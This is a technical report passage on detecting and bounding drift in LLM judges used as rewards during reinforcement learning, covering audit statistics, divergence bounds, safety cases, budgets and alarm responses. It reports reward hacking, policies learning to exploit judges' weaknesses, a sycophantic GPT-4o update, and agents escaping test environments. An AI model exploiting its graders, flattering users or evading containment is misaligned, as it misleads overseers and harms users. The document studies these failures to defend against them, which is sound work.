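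### Human standards that change

Human labels go out of date when, for example, a medical guideline changes, a software library drops a function, or a team decides that reports must cite a source for every figure. Ding and colleagues cite earlier research on "criteria drift", in which evaluators' judgments vary even when the model they are evaluating hasn't changed. There is little direct evidence on how often this affects the labels a reward is based on.

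Outdated labels can hide a real problem as well as cause a false alarm. Suppose a new citation rule means that 10% of the items in an anchor set should change from pass to fail. A live judge that has learned the rule will lose up to 10 points of accuracy against the old labels, while one that ignores it will look stable. The frozen judge will also look stable, because it still applies the old standard too.

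Relabelling a few old items will reveal a large change but may miss a moderate one. If each label is the majority vote of three people who each make mistakes on 10% of items, about 5% of labels will change by chance when new people relabel the set. For the 10% shift above, the paired test from earlier gives a z of only about 1.8 with 50 items, but about 3.5 with 200. If the standard really has changed, the team should relabel the whole anchor set. It can then compare the old judges' stored verdicts with the new labels, without running those judges again.

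New labels can be wrong too. Reviewers who have read a policy's reports for months may get used to its habits and stop objecting to them. If they then relabel the anchor set, the drift will become part of the team's standard. The team should therefore give some of the relabelling to people who haven't seen the policy's work, and should keep the old labels along with the instructions used to produce them.

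### Harms that appear only after long use

Audits usually judge one output or trajectory soon after the policy produces it. Some harms depend on what happens later, for example when a user acts on bad advice or comes to rely on a chatbot that always agrees.

The best-known case of user approval misleading a developer is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

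The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to a passage from OpenAI's account that Willison (2025) quotes. OpenAI thought that this and several other changes, each of which "had looked beneficial individually", might together have caused the problem. OpenAI's offline tests didn't detect the problem, and users in A/B tests, which compare versions on live traffic, liked the new model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that some testers said the model seemed slightly "off", but the positive user ratings persuaded the company to release it. OpenAI's first explanation, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

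This case is evidence that offline tests and user ratings can miss a problem. It is weaker evidence that some harms take months to appear, because users noticed the sycophancy within days. Its longer-term effects on users are much harder to measure, and a fast withdrawal leaves little time to observe them.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model, more positively than average when the conversations could distort their beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that a user's values or actions had actually been distorted, so people seem to notice some of these harms afterwards. But ratings stayed above average when there were signs that a user's beliefs about reality had been distorted. Asking users again later would therefore probably help with some harms more than others.

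OpenAI planned to let more users test models before release and to broaden its evaluations. More testers will help only if they answer different questions, because collecting more thumbs-up ratings would repeat the original mistake. A team could release a new policy to a small group, keep a similar group on the old one, and ask both a month later whether the model's advice worked. It could also have reviewers read several weeks of a consenting user's conversations as a whole, since agreement that seems harmless in one reply may not seem harmless across fifty. Both methods are too slow to guide a two-week training run. Testers can report unease much sooner, so the team should investigate it even when average scores look good.

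### Do the checks cover each other's gaps?

No team has to rely on a single check, and several of these problems are visible to another one:

| Problem | Check that can detect it | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The rubric omits something | Overall human verdicts without the rubric | Faults that reviewers also overlook |
| The judge changes away from the anchor examples | Human audits of new outputs | Errors too rare to appear in the audit |
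| Wrong answers persuade reviewers | Answer keys | Errors in work without a checkable result |
| A failure is rare | A frozen judge or program that reads every trajectory | Failures that neither one recognises |
| Old labels are wrong | Relabelling by new reviewers | Changes in standards that those reviewers don't know about |
| Harm appears later | Follow-up after release | Harm that users don't notice or that occurs before the follow-up |

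Combining frozen judges, human-labelled sets and human audits works much better than using any one of them, but shared errors limit the benefit, as they do with a panel of judges. Suppose three checks each miss 30% of bad outputs, including the same 10% that none of them can detect. Together they will miss about 11% if their other misses are independent, compared with 2.7% if all their misses were. If training raises the share that none can detect to 50%, they will together miss about half.

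Such shared gaps are likely because most of the checks depend on people's opinions of an output soon after reading it. People label the anchor set and carry out the audits, and judges learn partly from human preferences. Judges from different families also share errors. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found that outputs that scored well with the training judge also scored well on popular benchmarks that use other judges. A leaked anchor set is a separate source of false reassurance.

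Answer keys are the most independent check, but they can also mislead. In another of Raj and colleagues' runs, the score on a maths benchmark rose by about 35 points. Roughly 95% of that gain came from the policy putting its final answer in the required box more often, while accuracy among boxed answers hardly changed. The policy may already have known many of those answers.

All the checks can miss persuasive errors in work that nobody can verify, serious failures that are both rare and unforeseen, and harms that appear only after the evaluation has ended. Adding another judge or enlarging the anchor set does little about any of these. Giving reviewers more time and direct access to the evidence can reduce the persuasive errors that get through, and searching the trajectories more widely can reduce the number of rare failures missed. Dealing with the delayed harms requires the team to keep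 collecting evidence after release and to be able to withdraw the policy if that evidence shows harm.

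## From detecting drift to guaranteeing a bound

A team can run every check, find no drift and still not know how much it could have missed. An e-process, for example, limits the chance of a false alarm, but its silence puts no limit on the size of the gap. Someone who has to approve a run may want a stronger statement, such as: with 95% confidence, the live judge overrates this checkpoint's outputs by less than 0.05 on average. A procedure can support such statements if it computes a limit b from randomly chosen reviews and

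P(Jₜ − H ≤ b) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the permitted chance of a false claim, here 5%. The claim covers one policy, one mix of tasks and one standard of human judgment. To say anything about outputs outside that, the team needs assumptions about the judge or about how far training has moved the policy.

### Counting clean audits

Suppose reviewers read n random outputs from one checkpoint and find no failures, where a failure is an output that the judge overrates by more than 0.05. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1% and n is 300, that chance is 4.9%, so finding no failures in 300 outputs puts the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n.

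A bound on the failure rate also limits the judge's average overrating. If fewer than 1% of outputs are failures, each overrated by at most 1, and the judge overrates the rest by at most 0.05, the average is below 0.06.

A claim about 20 checkpoints together needs more reviews at each one, because every checkpoint adds another chance of a false claim. Splitting the 5% chance of error equally allows each checkpoint 0.25%, so 0.99ⁿ must be at most 0.0025. That takes 597 reviews per checkpoint, or about 12,000 in all.

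The team also has to commit to a plan before it sees the results. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 reviews to support the same 1% limit. If reviewers find one failure in the first 300 and the team then extends the sample to 473, it has given itself two chances to pass, and the chance of a false claim rises from 5% to about 7.5%.

Bounding the mean directly is harder. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to differences that can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, gives

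Jₜ − H ≤ average difference in the sample + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

With 300 reviews the last term is 0.14, so an observed gap of 0.19 guarantees only that the true gap is below 0.33. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.12, a normal approximation lowers that upper bound to 0.20. The approximation is usually reasonable, but it can fail when there are a few very large errors and the sample contains none of them.

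All these limits apply only to the policy that produced the audited outputs, not to the policy after the next update. The limits also assume that the reviewers are correct. If reviewers accept 65% of wrong answers, as people did in one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, 300 clean reviews could support a limit of about 3% at best.

The blind-solving judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and Zhou derives from this an upper limit of 1% on its false-positive rate. But the policy gave all of those answers to the same 128 questions, so the limit should be higher.

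### Limits set by accuracy

Some bounds follow from what the scores can be. On checkable tasks, the judge–truth gap is p − a, where p is now the judge's pass rate and a is the policy's accuracy. A pass rate can't exceed 1, so

p − a ≤ 1 − a

The judge can give false credit only to wrong answers, so the gap Jₜ − H can't exceed 1 − H. It reaches this ceiling when the judge accepts every answer. The same bound holds for graded scores between 0 and 1.

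No result could violate the bound if the team measures the pass rate and accuracy on the same answers, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. Experiments can test a version that uses the accuracy from before training and assumes that training doesn't make the policy less accurate. If accuracy fell from 84% to 70%, the gap could reach 0.30, which exceeds the ceiling of 0.16 implied by the starting accuracy.

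| Zhou's setting | Starting accuracy | Ceiling | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-billion-parameter policy, no reasoning | 20.9% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 8-billion-parameter policy, no reasoning | 32.0% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 4-billion-parameter policy with reasoning | 83.6% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 4-billion-parameter policy on TruthfulQA, a factual test | 89.3% | 0.11 | −0.04 |

In the two low-accuracy settings, the gap came within 0.06 of the ceiling, so the ceiling is a credible forecast of the gap there. It provides little information about a research agent whose accuracy nobody knows.

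Zhou also proposes a risk score, the judge's starting false-positive rate times 1 − a, and reports that it ranks settings by severity. It doesn't rank the four Qwen3 sizes in Zhou's comparison correctly. The 8-billion-parameter model has the lowest risk score, about 0.30, but the second-largest gap, 0.62. Its judge was the strictest before training but did not stay strict. The plain ceiling ranks the four sizes better.

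A judge that answers first and accepts only a match has a different limit. When the policy's answer is wrong, a match means that the judge's answer is wrong as well, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy on the problems the policy got wrong

The matching rule is enough for this step. Independence matters when the team takes the judge's accuracy from a separate test in which the judge worked blind, because seeing a wrong answer could make the judge less accurate than it was in that test.

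Teams often know only A, the judge's accuracy on all problems, and the difference can be large. Suppose A is 93%. If the policy fails 80 problems in 100, the judge's 7 errors can affect at most 9% of the wrong answers. If the policy fails only 10, those 7 errors could affect 70% of them. The gap has a simpler limit, because the judge can't wrongly accept more answers than it has errors:

p − a ≤ (1 − a) × false-positive rate ≤ 1 − A

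For Zhou's judge, this lowers the bound on the false-positive rate from 0.79 to 0.07. The measured rate was only about 1%, because two wrong answers rarely match. A policy could learn to predict the judge's mistakes, especially if the two share weights, and the rate would then rise towards the bound. The bound also requires the judge to stay as accurate during training as it was when measured. Like Liu and colleagues' limit on ranking errors, it is only as reliable as the labels used to measure accuracy.

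The limit also tests whether a judge works independently. When Zhou told the judge to solve the problem before scoring, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, whereas an independent solver with the same accuracy could accept at most 7%. Zhou calculates from this excess of 0.65 that at least 2 × 0.65² = 0.84 nats (1.2 bits) of information must have leaked from the displayed answer into the judge's own solution, assuming the judge did solve first and compare afterwards.

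### How far the policy has moved

That conversion uses Pinsker's inequality, which also gives the simplest bound on how much a fixed judge's error can change as the policy changes. The inequality is TV ≤ √(KL/2), where total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outputs.

If judge and human scores both run from 0 to 1, the judge's error on an output lies between −1 and 1. In the worst case, training moves a share TV of the probability from outputs that the judge underrates by 1 to outputs that it overrates by 1. Therefore

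change in mean error ≤ 2 × TV ≤ √(2 × KL)

A KL divergence of 0.02 allows the judge's mean error to change by 0.2, and a change that large can actually occur. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers, and the judge overrates the first by 1 and underrates the second by 1. If the policy moves from choosing them 50:50 to 60:40, the KL divergence is 0.02 and the judge's mean error goes from 0 to 0.2.

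When the starting gap is zero, the bound is useless once the KL divergence reaches 0.5, because it then allows a change of 1, which is the largest the gap can be. For a 1,000-token answer, a divergence of 0.5 is an average of 0.0005 per token. Wolf and colleagues' policies reached divergences above 200. If the live judge also changes, its movement has to be added to the bound.

The two-answer example needs a judge that was worthless from the start. A better bound uses the judge's record on the starting policy's outputs. Let s be the standard deviation of its errors there, and let P and Q be the probabilities that the trained and starting policies give to an output. The chi-squared divergence is

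χ² = average of (P/Q) over the trained policy's outputs − 1

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change in mean error to s × √χ². The move from 50:50 to 60:40 has a χ² of 0.04. With an s of 0.12, the error can change by only 0.024.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the same divergence to bound true improvement. They require a correlation r above zero between the judge's score and true quality on the starting policy's outputs. The argument runs as follows:

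1. Express the judge's score Z and true quality W in standard deviations from their starting means.
2. Split the judge's score into Z = rW + √(1 − r²) × U, where U is the part uncorrelated with true quality. U starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Training can raise the mean of U by at most √χ².
4. Solve for the mean of W.

The result is

true gain ≥ [judge's gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

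Suppose r is 0.8, χ² is 4 and the judge's mean score has risen by 1.5 standard deviations. True quality has then risen by at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8, or about 0.4 standard deviations. If χ² were 9, the lower bound would be about −0.4, so quality could have risen or fallen.

A team can estimate r from a few hundred human labels on the untrained policy's outputs. Estimating χ² is much harder, because a few outputs with a very large ratio P/Q can dominate the average. When scores have a maximum, the guarantee also stops being positive at a low χ². For example, if the judge's scores have a maximum of 1 and start with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean can rise by at most 2.5 standard deviations. With an r of 0.8, the guarantee is then positive only while χ² is below about 17. Since χ² is at least e^KL − 1, the guarantee cannot be positive for any policy with a KL divergence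 above 2.9.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the inequality into a training objective that subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the reward. The bound is zero at the starting policy, so a policy that maximises it can't have lower true reward than the starting policy, but it may not have higher true reward either.

For agents, the divergence has to cover the states they reach as well as their choices in each state. Small changes in each choice can lead to very different states, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that nearly every penalty on the choices alone fails to give a general guarantee. One of their tests used a simulator of diabetes patients with a reward that put the cost of insulin ahead of health. The starting policy's true score was −72.6 (in thousands). Training lowered it to −599 without a penalty and to −73.4 with a KL penalty on the choices, but raised it to −47.6 with a χ² penalty on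 states and choices together.

The advantage was much smaller for language models, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. True reward was 16.37 at the start, 9.16 without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. The KL result had a standard deviation of 0.27 across five runs, so the 0.13 difference between the two penalties could easily be noise. All these figures also use the best penalty strength for each method, which a team could identify only with access to the true reward.

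### Rare outputs with enormous scores

A KL penalty can fail completely if a few outputs have extreme scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the reward as true quality plus a heavy-tailed error, one whose chance of being very large shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that some policy then earns an arbitrarily high mean reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

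The construction raises the probability that an output scores above a high threshold t to 1/t. These outputs alone then add at least about 1 to the mean. In the invented example below, that probability starts at 1/t³.

| Threshold t | Chance before | Chance after | KL divergence | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 1,000 |
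| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 10,000 |

The reward gain stays the same or increases while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. True quality hardly changes, because the policy behaves as before on nearly every task. The values in the χ² column increase, so a penalty on χ² would discourage this change, at least when the scores have a finite variance.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors instead have light tails and are independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality has no maximum. They concede that independence probably doesn't hold in practice. For example, it fails if a judge overrates long answers and length affects quality.

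Tests of two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, found mostly light-tailed reward distributions. In a search for high-scoring token sequences, even the best one would have raised the mean reward by less than 0.03 if used in 1% of answers, at a KL divergence of about 13. These results don't establish that other reward models also have light tails.

An LLM judge that scores every output between 0 and 1 has no heavy tail, so this particular failure can't happen. That is a good reason to keep scores bounded, though bounded scores didn't protect Zhou's judge from ordinary exploitation. The bound has to apply to each output, because Kwa and colleagues show that squashing only the average reward into a fixed range leaves the problem in place. A team that adds up step rewards over a long trajectory should check how large the total can get.

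### Why an imperfect judge stays exploitable

A team might want a judge for which higher scores never mean worse outputs. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

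A judge can rank every output correctly and still score a worse policy higher. Suppose three answers have true qualities of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the judge scores them 1, 0.5 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle answer has a true quality of 0.6 and a judge score of 0.5. A policy that gives the best answer 55% of the time and the worst 45% averages 0.55 on both measures, so the judge scores it higher even though its true quality is lower.

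This happens because a policy's mean reward is a weighted average of its outputs' rewards. Unless the two sets of rewards have the same relative spacing, some change in the weights raises one average and lowers the other. Considering only policies that the judge rates highly doesn't rule out such changes. A KL limit can only reduce the possible loss, because even a small neighbourhood of the starting policy contains such changes.

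Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. It counts a reversal that lowers the true reward by 0.05, as in the example, and one that training would never reach, so a reward can be hackable without being hacked. For a finite set of policies, some useful rewards never reverse the true order. A team choosing among 20 saved checkpoints has a finite set, but it still needs human evidence to know whether its judge is one of those rewards. Skalse and colleagues recommend training in a controlled setting and validating the resulting policy before deployment, which means the evidence must come from measurements of the policy and not from the judge's design.

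### Safety cases for training

Other industries already present such proof in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

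The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should clean up training data, tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment, and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. Developers should also track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds for blocking a run, and store transcripts so that nobody can alter them. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment.

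The review procedure is unusually adversarial. 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes a dissent report in which another staff member looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately. Several senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and auditors get enough access to check the claims. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including as a grader. This tracing matters most in self-rewarding loops.

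A bound on how often the judge overrates outputs could support the claim that training isn't rewarding exploits. A team might state with 95% confidence that the judge seriously overrates fewer than 1% of outputs on the run's own prompts at a named checkpoint, and report the measured rate of reviewer error. A colleague who disagreed could check the sampling, repeat some of the reviews and challenge the definition of a serious error.

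Permission to continue training, however, concerns policies that don't exist yet. Only the distance bounds apply to policies trained after an audited checkpoint, and they are useful only very close to it. To keep the possible change in mean error below 0.02, the KL divergence from that checkpoint would have to stay below 0.0002. In practice, the case for continuing has to rest on a commitment to audit again and to stop if the audit fails.

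A limit of 1% is also too loose for severe failures. In a run of a million trajectories, a failure rate just under 1% means nearly 10,000 bad ones, and showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million clean reviews. Some failures, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment, need to happen only once to be serious. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) therefore relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when the company is less sure of a model's alignment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi wasn't sure that even a full version of the September guidelines would be enough, but thought it would be far ahead of current practice.

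## Budget, schedule and response to an alarm

A team that commits to continued auditing needs dates, a budget and an agreed response to a bad result. This section uses an invented run of 20 checkpoints as an example. The policy is an agent that does long research and computer tasks, and the team sometimes retrains its live judge. The sample sizes and thresholds are assumptions that another team would adjust.

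| When | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Before training | Has people label an anchor set and audit 300 of the untrained policy's trajectories |
| Every checkpoint | Runs the policy on 500 open-ended prompts and 500 checkable tasks. The live judge and its frozen starting copy score all 1,000 attempts, and a stronger frozen judge from another developer (the outside judge) scores the open-ended ones. The live judge also rescores 500 anchor items, and a program searches every trajectory for known severe failures |
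| Checkpoints 5, 10 and 15 | Has people audit 300 new trajectories |
| Checkpoint 20, before release | Has reviewers who are new to the run audit 300 trajectories, and opens 300 anchor items that it had kept sealed |

Drift can do a lot of damage in five checkpoints, so any of these results should trigger an extra audit of 150 trajectories straight away:

- The difference between the live judge's mean score and the starting copy's, on the same outputs, changes by more than 0.03.
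- The live judge's mean score rises at two checkpoints in a row while the outside judge's falls.
- The live judge's false-positive rate on checkable tasks is more than three standard errors above its starting value.
- The program finds a severe failure, or a tester reports that the policy seems off.

Half of the extra audit sample should come from the outputs that triggered the alarm and half from the rest, with the sampling rates recorded as in any stratified audit.

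### What the plan costs

The cost depends mostly on how long people take to review a trajectory. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked errors that a judge had already flagged, which took about 20 minutes per customer-service trajectory and 30 minutes per data-analysis trajectory. An audit takes longer because reviewers also have to look for errors that the judge missed. *Counsel* cites an estimate of about two hours for a trajectory from SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. *MAADBench* (2026) breaks down what appears to be the same estimate into a 40-minute first reading and four 20-minute checks.

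The plan therefore assumes one hour per audited trajectory, to cover one reading and one check, and two hours per anchor item, to cover three independent readings.

Hourly rates vary even more. *MAADBench* uses $20. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) values lawyers' time at $125 for those recruited through Snorkel AI and $1,000 for those from partner firms, although many of them worked unpaid. *Metric Match* (2026) gives up to $500 for cancer specialists. The plan assumes $125.

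The plan assumes that each judge call costs $0.68. This figure comes from *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where judging 305 computer-use trajectories of about 145,000 input tokens each with GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort cost $206.26 in total. Judging a research report with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less, at $0.27 in *DRBench Pro* (2026), and Li paid $0.00156 for a strong judge to score a short answer of about 600 tokens.

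| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for 800 anchor items (500 in use, 300 sealed) | 1,600 hours | $200,000 |
| Audit before training | 300 hours | $37,500 |
| Audits at checkpoints 5, 10 and 15 | 900 hours | $112,500 |
| Audit before release | 300 hours | $37,500 |
| Reserve for two extra audits | 300 hours | $37,500 |
| Two more readings of 100 audited trajectories, to refresh the anchor set | 133 hours | $16,700 |
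| Judge calls | 62,600 calls | $42,600 |
| Total | | $484,300 |

These figures leave out engineers' time and the cost of running the policy. They also leave out any known wrong answers the team mixes into audits to test its reviewers. Every hundred of those would add $12,500.

Human labour makes up 91% of the total cost. Even at $20 an hour, this labour would cost about $71,000, which is more than the judge calls cost. The anchor set is the largest single item, but later runs can reuse much of it. Every run needs its own audits.

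A cheaper judge saves little. GPT-5.6 Luna at maximum effort cost Wang and colleagues $0.05 per trajectory, which would reduce the total here by about 8%. Luna and Sol both had a macro-F1 of 93.3 at recognising whether a step completed a subgoal. At recognising whether a step made progress, Luna scored 52.8, compared with 69.8 for Sol and 94.1 for people. Luna may therefore be good enough to score finished results, but not to judge how the agent reached them.

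This plan's estimate of human hours is more likely to be too low than too high. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), a vendor estimated 1,960 hours for a set of 850 computer-use trajectories but took 6,077.5, because calibration added review passes. Those hours include recording the trajectories, but the two main rounds of review alone took 2.9 hours per trajectory. If this plan's human hours overran by the same factor, they would cost about $1.4 million. Labelling every step would also be far more expensive than judging whole trajectories, since Wang and colleagues' annotators spent 5 to 20 hours per task on it. In most audits, reviewers should give a verdict on the whole trajectory and their reasons for it.

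Comparing outputs in pairs may save time. Lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study took less than half as long to choose the better of two legal documents as to score documents against a rubric. Their choices also matched the intended order of quality much better, with a mean rank correlation of 0.91 compared with 0.15 for rubric scores. The researchers created the quality levels by varying a model's prompt, so real differences may be harder to rank. Paired comparisons can show whether checkpoint 10 is better than checkpoint 5, but they don't measure the gap between judge and human scores or the share of bad outputs.

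### Halving the human budget

Halving every human sample would save about $221,000. The table shows the smallest drift the team would have an 80% chance of detecting at a given check, if each measure has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the run. As in earlier examples, the differences between judge and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.12, and the judge's verdict changes on 16% of anchor items.

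| Measurement | Full budget | Half budget |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the judge–human gap since the first audit (scale 0–1) | 0.033 | 0.046 |
| Change in accuracy on the anchor set | 6.9 points | 9.7 points |
| Upper limit on the failure rate after an audit with no failures | 1% | 2% |

The first two figures rise by about 41%, because standard errors depend on the square root of the sample size. The limit on rare failures doubles.

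The team could instead skip the audits at checkpoints 5 and 15, which would save 600 hours without making the other audits less precise. Reviewers might then not see early drift until checkpoint 10. Skipping these audits is reasonable if the team mainly fears exploits that the outside judge or the checkable tasks would detect, since a detection would still trigger an extra audit, but it is a poor choice for open-ended work where only people are likely to notice the errors.

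### When to retrain the live judge

A team can retrain its judge on a fixed schedule or when the judge's errors exceed a limit. *PromptOps* compared the two for a judge that rated online-shopping conversations, using an algorithm to revise the judge's prompt. Each stream had 500 conversation turns, and the mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214. The fixed schedule revised the prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, so the first revision after the change came 51 turns later. The error-based method revised the prompt whenever the average error over a recent window of turns reached a threshold, but could not revise it again until a full window of new labels had been collected.

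| Rule | Average error, first revision method | Average error, second revision method |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Last 20 turns, threshold 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Last 50 turns, threshold 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The errors are on a scale from 1 to 5. Seven of the eight combinations of window, threshold and method matched or beat the fixed schedule. The most responsive setting did best, but it also revised the prompt more often. The evidence comes from one dataset with three repetitions, and the judge immediately received a human score for every turn.

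A training run has far fewer labels. In the example plan they arrive in batches of 300, five checkpoints apart, so a rule based on human labels can't react within 20 outputs. The team should therefore use the automatic checks to decide when to pay for an extra audit, and use the audit to decide whether to retrain. Reacting quickly also matters more in training, because the policy learns from the judge's errors while the team waits.

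Frequent revision can also make a judge less accurate. With one method that rewrites the rubric, the judge's error was typically 58% below that of the original prompt before the change and 12% above it just afterwards. The revised rubric had probably become too specialised to the earlier conversations. A retrained judge should therefore have to pass on both the old anchor items and the latest audited trajectories before it supplies any reward.

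### Refreshing one part at a time

| Part | When to replace it | Comparison to make first |
|---|---|---|
| Live judge | When an audit or the anchor set shows too much error | Old and new versions on the anchor set and the latest audited trajectories |
| Frozen starting copy | Never during the run | None |
| Outside judge | When its provider withdraws it, or it agrees with people no better than the live judge does | Old and new judges on the same 500 new trajectories |
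| Anchor set | 100 items after the audit at checkpoint 10, apart from a fixed core | Live judge and starting copy on the old and new items |
| Checkable tasks | When the policy solves nearly all of them, or after a leak | Current and untrained policies on the old and new tasks |

Checkable tasks are the cheapest part to refresh if a program can generate both the tasks and their answers. *MAADBench* generates escape-room puzzles for groups of agents this way and puts the cost of labelling another trajectory at about zero. It recommends generating new trajectories when the underlying models change, because new models may fail in new ways.

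Suppose the team retrains the live judge, replaces 100 anchor items and switches to a new outside judge on the same day, and accuracy on the anchor set falls from 84% to 78%. The retrained judge may be worse, or the new items may be harder. The new outside judge can't help the team tell which, because it has no earlier scores for comparison. If the team replaces the anchor items at checkpoint 10, the live judge at 11 and the outside judge at 12, it can compare results before and after each change while the other two components stay the same. Having another judge score 500 trajectories during the overlap costs $340, less than 1% of the cost of a full audit.

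### Where supervision helps an agent most

Reviewers can comment on an agent's plan, its reasoning, its output or the result of running that output. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared comments at these stages in two systems where a model invents its own training tasks and then solves them. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did all the supervision instead of people. It commented at each stage, and the system added a summary of its comments to the agent's prompt for later steps.

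The researchers then removed the comments on one stage at a time. Average performance on five measures of coding, maths and safety fell by these amounts:

| Stage without comments | Fall in performance |
|---|---|
| Result of running the code | 14.3% |
| Reasoning | 6.2% |
| Choice of task | 5.2% |
| Plan | 3.1% |
| Output | 1.7% |

Comments on results summarised how many solutions in a batch had passed an automatic check, so they contained information that the other comments lacked. The overseer provided most of the benefit by reviewing each stage only 30–40% of the time. These findings are only indirect support for giving reviewers the results of an agent's actions first and reviewing a sample. Shi and colleagues measured how much the comments improved the agent, which may differ from how well they would reveal drift, and human reviewers may be better than a language model at finding faults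 in a plan.

The supervision made the agents harder to corrupt. The largest agent in one of the systems resisted 73% of 41 tests that tempted it to repeat highly rated but improper behaviour, compared with 34% without supervision and 44% with fixed safety instructions. Training steps took about 11% longer for this agent, but that figure understates the extra computing required, because the overseer occupied four of the server's eight GPUs.

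### What to do after an alarm

The team should first rule out faults in its own measurements, such as a new version of a judge accessed through an API, a broken score parser or a wrong answer key. These checks take minutes. If they find no fault, the pattern of the alarm suggests where to look next.

| Alarm | Likely cause | Confirming test | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the anchor set fell | The latest update made the live judge worse | Rescore the items with the previous judge, and have new annotators relabel 200 of them in case standards have changed | Restore the previous judge, roll the policy back to the checkpoint before the update, and retrain the judge on all the labels so far. If standards have changed, relabel the set instead |
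| Live judge and starting copy diverged on new outputs, but the anchor set is steady | The live judge treats a new kind of output differently, rightly or wrongly | Have people label outputs on which the two disagree, plus a random sample | If people side with the live judge, continue and add examples to the anchor set. If they side with the starting copy, roll back both judge and policy and add human data on these outputs |
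| Audits worsened, but the anchor set and the difference between the judges are steady | The policy is exploiting a weakness that both judges share, or the reviewers have become stricter | Mix trajectories from an earlier audit into a new one, without telling reviewers which are which | If the old trajectories keep their scores, stop training on this judge, return to the last checkpoint with a good audit, and change the rubric or judging procedure. If they score lower, recalibrate the reviewers |
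| Judge accepts more wrong answers on checkable tasks | Exploitation, or only hard tasks are left | Compare tasks that the policy failed at both checkpoints | If the rate rose on those tasks too, pause, audit open-ended work, and have the judge solve each task before it sees the answer |
| Policy solves fewer checkable tasks | Training has damaged an ability, or the environment has changed | Rerun an old checkpoint in the current environment | If the old checkpoint still does well, roll the policy back and find out what the reward left out |

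Restoring a judge that has given bad rewards isn't enough, because the policy keeps what it learned from them. A rollback from checkpoint 10 to checkpoint 5 discards a quarter of the run, so the team will be under pressure to explain the alarm away. It should therefore agree on how to respond to alarms before training starts. The team should stop the run altogether after a severe failure, after a second alarm of the same kind following a rollback, or when the confirming test leaves the cause unclear.

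A check stops being independent once it is added to the reward. If the outside judge detected that the policy was padding its reports, rewarding the policy for satisfying that judge might stop the padding. But the policy would also start learning that judge's weaknesses, as it did with the three judges in Zhou's reward, and the outside judge's agreement with the original reward judge would no longer be independent evidence. Shi and colleagues' overseer isn't an independent check either, because its comments go into the agent's prompt. A team that wants to add its outside judge to the reward should first choose a replacement, test it against human labels, and have the old and new outside judges score the same batch.

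Human labels need the same separation. The team might randomly split the 300 trajectories audited at checkpoint 10, using 200 to retrain the live judge and keeping 100 for the anchor set. All attempts at the same prompt should go into the same set.
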